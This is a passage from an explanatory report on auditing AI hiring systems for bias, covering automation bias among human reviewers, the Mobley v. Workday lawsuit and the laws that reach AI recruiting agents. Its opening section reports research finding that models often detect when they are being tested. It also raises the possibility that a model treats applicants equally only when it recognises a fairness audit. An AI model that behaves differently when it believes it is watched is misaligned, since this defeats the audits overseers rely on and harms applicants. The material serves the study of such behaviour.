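Recent models often detect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model treated applicants equally only when it detected signs of a fairness audit, a good audit result would not show that it treated them equally in actual use.

Recognition is difficult to measure because a model may detect that it is in a test without its output showing this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal numbers of all six models it studied differed between test requests and ordinary ones. Given one request of each kind, a simple detector trained on those numbers could pick out the test more than 70% of the time. Results also depend on how researchers ask. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that a question that detected recognition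 well in one model could do barely better than chance in another.

Vohra and Ravikiran measured how often models recognized fairness audits. They showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for. When the request had contained four applications that were identical except for the names, the models, answering in their own words, called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The figure was 2% when the applications also differed in quality, and zero for single applications. When a multiple-choice question included "fairness test" as an option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised audits. But they also chose it for 74% of similar requests that contained no comparison between groups, so the option itself probably suggested the answer.

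This is fairly reassuring for audits that submit one application at a time, as most paired audits of hiring do. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant gap in their disguised rankings, so disguise did not reveal a hidden bias in those models. But in Lukk's test of charitable aid, the gaps were several times larger when he disguised the comparison.

None of these results shows how much recognising a test changes the gap between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran could not isolate this effect, because the cases in which the models recognised the test were also those in which the applications were identical except for one detail. The models ranked those applicants equally whether they differed in race or only in a hobby. An employer could get closer to an answer by mixing paired cases into its ordinary applications and comparing the results with those of an open audit.

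### Which discrimination auditors can find

Current methods are most reliable when the auditor knows which signal to change and tests the exact model, instructions and answer format that the institution uses.

| Kind of discrimination | Can auditors detect it? |
|---|---|
| A gap of several points caused by a name or a stated characteristic | Yes, with a few thousand pairs |
| A gap of less than one point | Only with tens of thousands of pairs, or many repeated tests of the same cases |
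| A penalty for dialect, college or neighbourhood | Yes, if someone thinks to test that signal |
| A gap that appears only with certain instructions or company details | Only if the audit includes them |
| Vaguer or more numerous reasons for refusing one group | Yes, by comparing reasons across pairs, but not by reading them singly |
| Exclusion before anyone applies | Not from applications or decisions alone |
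| A target that undervalues one group | Not without separate evidence of the true outcome |
| Bias that disappears when the model recognises a test | Not reliably |

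## Whether human review and the law can correct unfair decisions

An audit can show that a system treats two groups differently, but someone still has to change the decisions. Many institutions rely on an employee to check the software's recommendations before they take effect. If that fails, the people affected can sue or complain to a regulator. Advanced AI makes both human review and legal action harder, because the reviewer may be less capable than the system and several companies may share responsibility for one decision.

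### What policies expect of reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others let software advise officials, who can reject its advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human oversight. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act also relied on human oversight, which it called "strictly necessary" for reducing risks to safety and fundamental rights. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require.

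An agency can get round a restriction on fully automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on each one. Some laws let people request a human review afterwards, but by then the decision may already have harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or money to pursue a review.

Officials who are free to disagree with software often defer to it anyway, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. When police in London tested live face recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often, as in Kentucky, to detain people whose scores favored release.

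None of the policies that demand meaningful oversight defines the term. They generally call for a reviewer who has the power to overrule the system, understands how it works and weighs other information. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in a recommendation even when it was wrong, and others in which seeing a model's workings made people worse at spotting its errors. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

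Some of the evidence is more favourable. An evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the errors made by a program that helps them decide which families to investigate for child neglect or abuse. Green acknowledges this result but thinks most research is unfavourable. Much of that research used experiments with volunteers and simple prediction tools, so it does not rule out that an organisation could train good reviewers. But it suggests that an agency should test its reviewers before relying on them.

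Green also argues that human review lets an agency take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its failures on staff who did not choose or design the system. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected.

He finds a similar problem in the *Loomis* ruling, which let Wisconsin judges consult COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence. If judges may use the score only when they would have chosen the same sentence without it, the score serves no purpose. To improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and the court's safeguard then depends on judges noticing when it has changed them wrongly.

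### An experiment with biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct a biased hiring system, using results from 528 Americans recruited online. For each job, such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Two applicants were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose the unqualified applicant. In each remaining trial, the participant had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often the majority was white.

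Participants made one choice without AI and three with recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI system's. Some recommendations were neutral, some moderately favoured one group and some recommended only applicants from that group. The researchers based the moderate bias on how strongly three real language models had preferred white applicants when ranking résumés, then reversed it to favour the other groups.

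| AI recommendations | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured white applicants about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured white applicants about a quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| White applicants only | 90% | 85% |
| Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants only | 9% | 14% |

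When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended only one group, they resisted a little but still followed its recommendations most of the time. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants.

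The experiment shows how readily reviewers pass on a bias, not how biased real recommendations are. Its moderate bias was far larger than the gaps between names that Gao and colleagues found in newer models. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and nobody's job depended on their choices. The applicants were equally qualified, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Recruiters might resist more if the AI passed over someone who was clearly better qualified.

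But equal qualifications also make this kind of bias hard for a reviewer to catch. A shortlist of two white men and one Black man is unremarkable when all of them can do the job. The bias appears only across hundreds of shortlists, and each participant saw four. An employer is therefore more likely to find it by comparing the system's recommendations over a year than by telling recruiters to examine each one more closely.

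Wilson and colleagues also tried an exercise that measures how quickly people associate racial groups with high or low status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. People who completed it before reading the résumés seemed to select applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the exercise needs a larger test before employers rely on it.

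In many companies, no one reviews rejected applicants. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a later survey in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions, and half said their tools automatically rejected up to 50% of applications. The surveys used different questions, so they do not establish a trend.

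### Reviewing a more capable system

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement between reviewer and software as a sign that the review is not genuine. Green notes that European and British data protection authorities have warned that a decision may then count as fully automated. This inference makes sense for a poor system but not for a very good one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 990 right. A reviewer who overrules it 100 times to show independence can correct at most 10 mistakes, so at least 90 of the changes replace a right decision with a wrong one.

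This calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what a right decision is. The Virginia judges who were lenient towards young offenders had aims besides preventing crime, and a more accurate system would give them no reason to be less lenient.

Reviewers can also make useful checks without being better than the system at prediction. A clerk can check whether a criminal record belongs to the defendant. A recruiter can confirm that an applicant has a licence that the system marked as missing. Someone with no technical training can ask why a hospital is predicting costs when it wants to help the sickest patients. Reviewers need access to the relevant information and enough time to examine it, but a recruiter with a minute for each résumé does not have enough time.

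An institution could give the reviewer an AI assistant or have another model do the review. That would help with facts that are tedious to check, but capable models tend to make similar mistakes. If the model that made the decision and the model used to check it both undervalue applicants who write in African American English, their agreement would make the decision look sounder than it is.

When an AI agent recruits workers, a person who approves its final shortlist has not reviewed its decisions about where to advertise or whom to contact. Asking for approval at every step would restore some control but remove much of the reason for using an agent. The employer could instead approve the search criteria beforehand and later compare the people the agent contacted with the wider pool of qualified workers.

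### The claims against Workday

When human review fails, a rejected applicant can go to court, although it may be unclear whom to sue. The leading American test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen applications. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes it as the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening.

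Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. According to his complaint, he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, and another was for a role at Hewlett Packard Enterprise with requirements that matched those of his existing contract job there. He alleges that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled.

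Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that the laws in question cover employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal employment laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, meaning people or companies that act for it, so the possible agent was Workday, not its software. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, whether it performs that function with people or with AI.

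She explained why with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. In that case, nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be.

Lin rejected Mobley's separate argument that Workday was an employment agency. Under the law, an employment agency is a business that finds workers for employers, and Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday did this. An AI recruiting agent that searches for candidates and contacts them would be closer to that definition, so its maker might be liable as an employment agency.

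### What the court has decided

At this stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would make a plausible case. The 2024 ruling therefore did not establish that Workday rejected Mobley or that its tools discriminate. The claims that went forward were for disparate impact, not intentional discrimination.

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally let people aged 40 and over join together in the age claim. By then, four other applicants had described sending hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews. Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone, but its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought Workday could take part in a decision without automatically rejecting people.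 The ruling's only immediate effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the case, so the standard of proof was low.

Workday had warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Law and the Workplace (2025) reported that, according to Workday's filings, 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its software. That figure counts applications, not people, and one person can send hundreds. It may also include many applications that recruiters rejected without any AI rating.

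In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the company's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers broke the law. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to sue a California-based company under California law.

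Lin also allowed a disability claim by one plaintiff, who alleges that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave or gaps in employment. The plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer, according to HR Dive. Workday denies wrongdoing and told Sellers's publication that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at protected traits. Even if true, that does not rebut a claim about proxies. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

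The following month the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still disagree with her.

### Workday's argument that it decided nothing

The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

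Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine each job separately. Two companies built the three tools at issue, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a recommendation is harmless just because a recruiter makes the final decision. But it did not test Workday's tools, and a recruiter who never looked at a rating could not have followed it. SCHUFA similarly argued that lenders made the final decisions, and lost because they relied so heavily on its score. The American case against Workday may also depend on evidence of how recruiters used the ratings.

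Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged tool and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications to any large employer fail, so a list of failures could look much the same whether or not the tools reduced someone's chances. Similar success rates at the two groups of employers would be strong evidence for Workday's point.

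A more serious problem for the plaintiffs is that the data they obtained from Workday does not record age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. The software might still respond to age through a proxy, such as the 1995 graduation year on Mobley's résumé, but the plaintiffs need to estimate applicants' ages before they can measure a gap between age groups.

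If Lin breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, but few could afford to. A single applicant's rejections are also weak evidence of whether a tool disadvantages older people in general. The law requires a comparison between groups, and the evidence needed to make it is in the records of Workday and its customers.

### Which laws would reach an AI agent

Suppose an employer asks a general-purpose model to recruit ten engineers. The model chooses where to advertise, contacts candidates, ranks them and rejects most. Most existing laws would cover at least part of this work, but fewer would cover the early steps or the company that developed the model.

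| Law | Main rule | Would it reach the recruiting agent? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employment law | Employers and their agents may not discriminate | Yes for the employer; uncertain for the model's developer |
| GDPR (EU) | Restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" | Yes if the model rejects people alone; less clear if someone approves its choices |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Requires a yearly independent bias audit and notice to candidates | Probably for ranking and screening, less clearly for advertising |
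| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covers output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person | Yes for rankings and recommendations, from January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers cannot use automation as a defence to a discrimination claim | Yes, if its output is a substantial factor in the decision |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Forbids AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect | Yes, if it has that effect |

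Under Lin's reasoning, employers cannot escape federal law by delegating hiring to software. It is less certain whether the model's developer would be liable. Workday sells products for screening applicants, and its customers allegedly delegated that task to it, but a company that sells access to a general-purpose model may not know that anyone is using it for hiring. A court might instead hold the employer responsible, or an intermediary that built a recruiting product with the model.

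The GDPR has the loophole that Green described, because an employee's approval could make a decision look only partly automated. The CJEU's later ruling on SCHUFA narrowed the loophole. If an employer relies heavily on the model's rankings, producing them might count as an automated decision even though a person sends the rejection.

The state and city laws are newer. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's rule took effect on October 1, 2026. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation that "meaningfully alters" the outcome. A language model that ranks CVs easily fits this description. An agent's decision to advertise at only a few universities fits less well, because the people it excludes may never have given it any data. Connecticut's human rights commission may consider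 an employer's bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

An employer could not avoid Colorado's law simply by having a recruiter approve each ranking. However, the law focuses on transparency. Telling applicants that a model ranked them may help them complain, but it does not show whether the ranking was fair.

New York City's law shows that a requirement may achieve little without effective enforcement. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. According to Mills, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the enforcement ineffective in December 2025. The responsible city department had misdirected complaints and checked employers' published audits only superficially. It agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

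The penalties could matter if the department imposed them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe as much as $44,000. But a yearly audit suits a tool that stays the same all year, and a language model and its instructions may change many times between audits.

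By contrast, Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority. The order did not end private lawsuits, and Lin has made most of her rulings on the disparate-impact claims against Workday since it was signed. But it leaves more of the work to applicants, who have to find lawyers, obtain companies' records and pay for experts. This will make the most difference where discrimination is not obvious and only a statistical analysis could reveal it.

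### Why a system can be hard to withdraw

A court ruling or a failed audit cannot correct unfair decisions if the institution is unable to stop using the software. Workday says its customers can switch its AI features on and off, so withdrawing one may be easy. But an agent that advertises jobs, interviews candidates and writes to them has no such switch for the unfair part of its work, so the employer would have to rebuild the whole process around people or another system.

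Money is one obstacle. Wilson and colleagues cite a company that reported saving more than £1 million and cutting its hiring time by 90% with AI screening. If the company stopped using it, it would lose those savings, perhaps while competitors kept theirs.

Having people read the applications may take less work than it seems. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, so the 1.1 billion rejected applications average about 96,000 per customer. At a minute each, roughly the pace of the participants in the experiment, reading them would take about 1,600 hours, less than one employee's working year. Large employers receive far more than the average, and some customers may not use the recruiting software. Hurried reading would also bring back human discrimination. But many employers could probably manage without a screening tool if a court or regulator required it.

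Skills lost to automation may be hard to replace. Green cites research showing that when software takes over part of a task, people can lose the ability to do that part and find the rest harder. A welfare office that has relied on a program for ten years may have no caseworkers who remember how to assess a claim without it. Its recent records would also reflect the program's advice, so managers would have trouble telling what caseworkers would have decided on their own.

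An institution could reduce both problems by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation. The staff would keep their skills, and the institution could compare their decisions with the software's. But if the software were much more accurate, people in the sample would receive worse decisions, so this would be harder to justify for medical treatment than for job interviews.

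Green's main safeguard would apply before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, show evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Amsterdam could easily abandon Smart Check because caseworkers were still doing the job during the pilot. An agency that plans to replace its caseworkers could run a similar trial and keep them until it ends.
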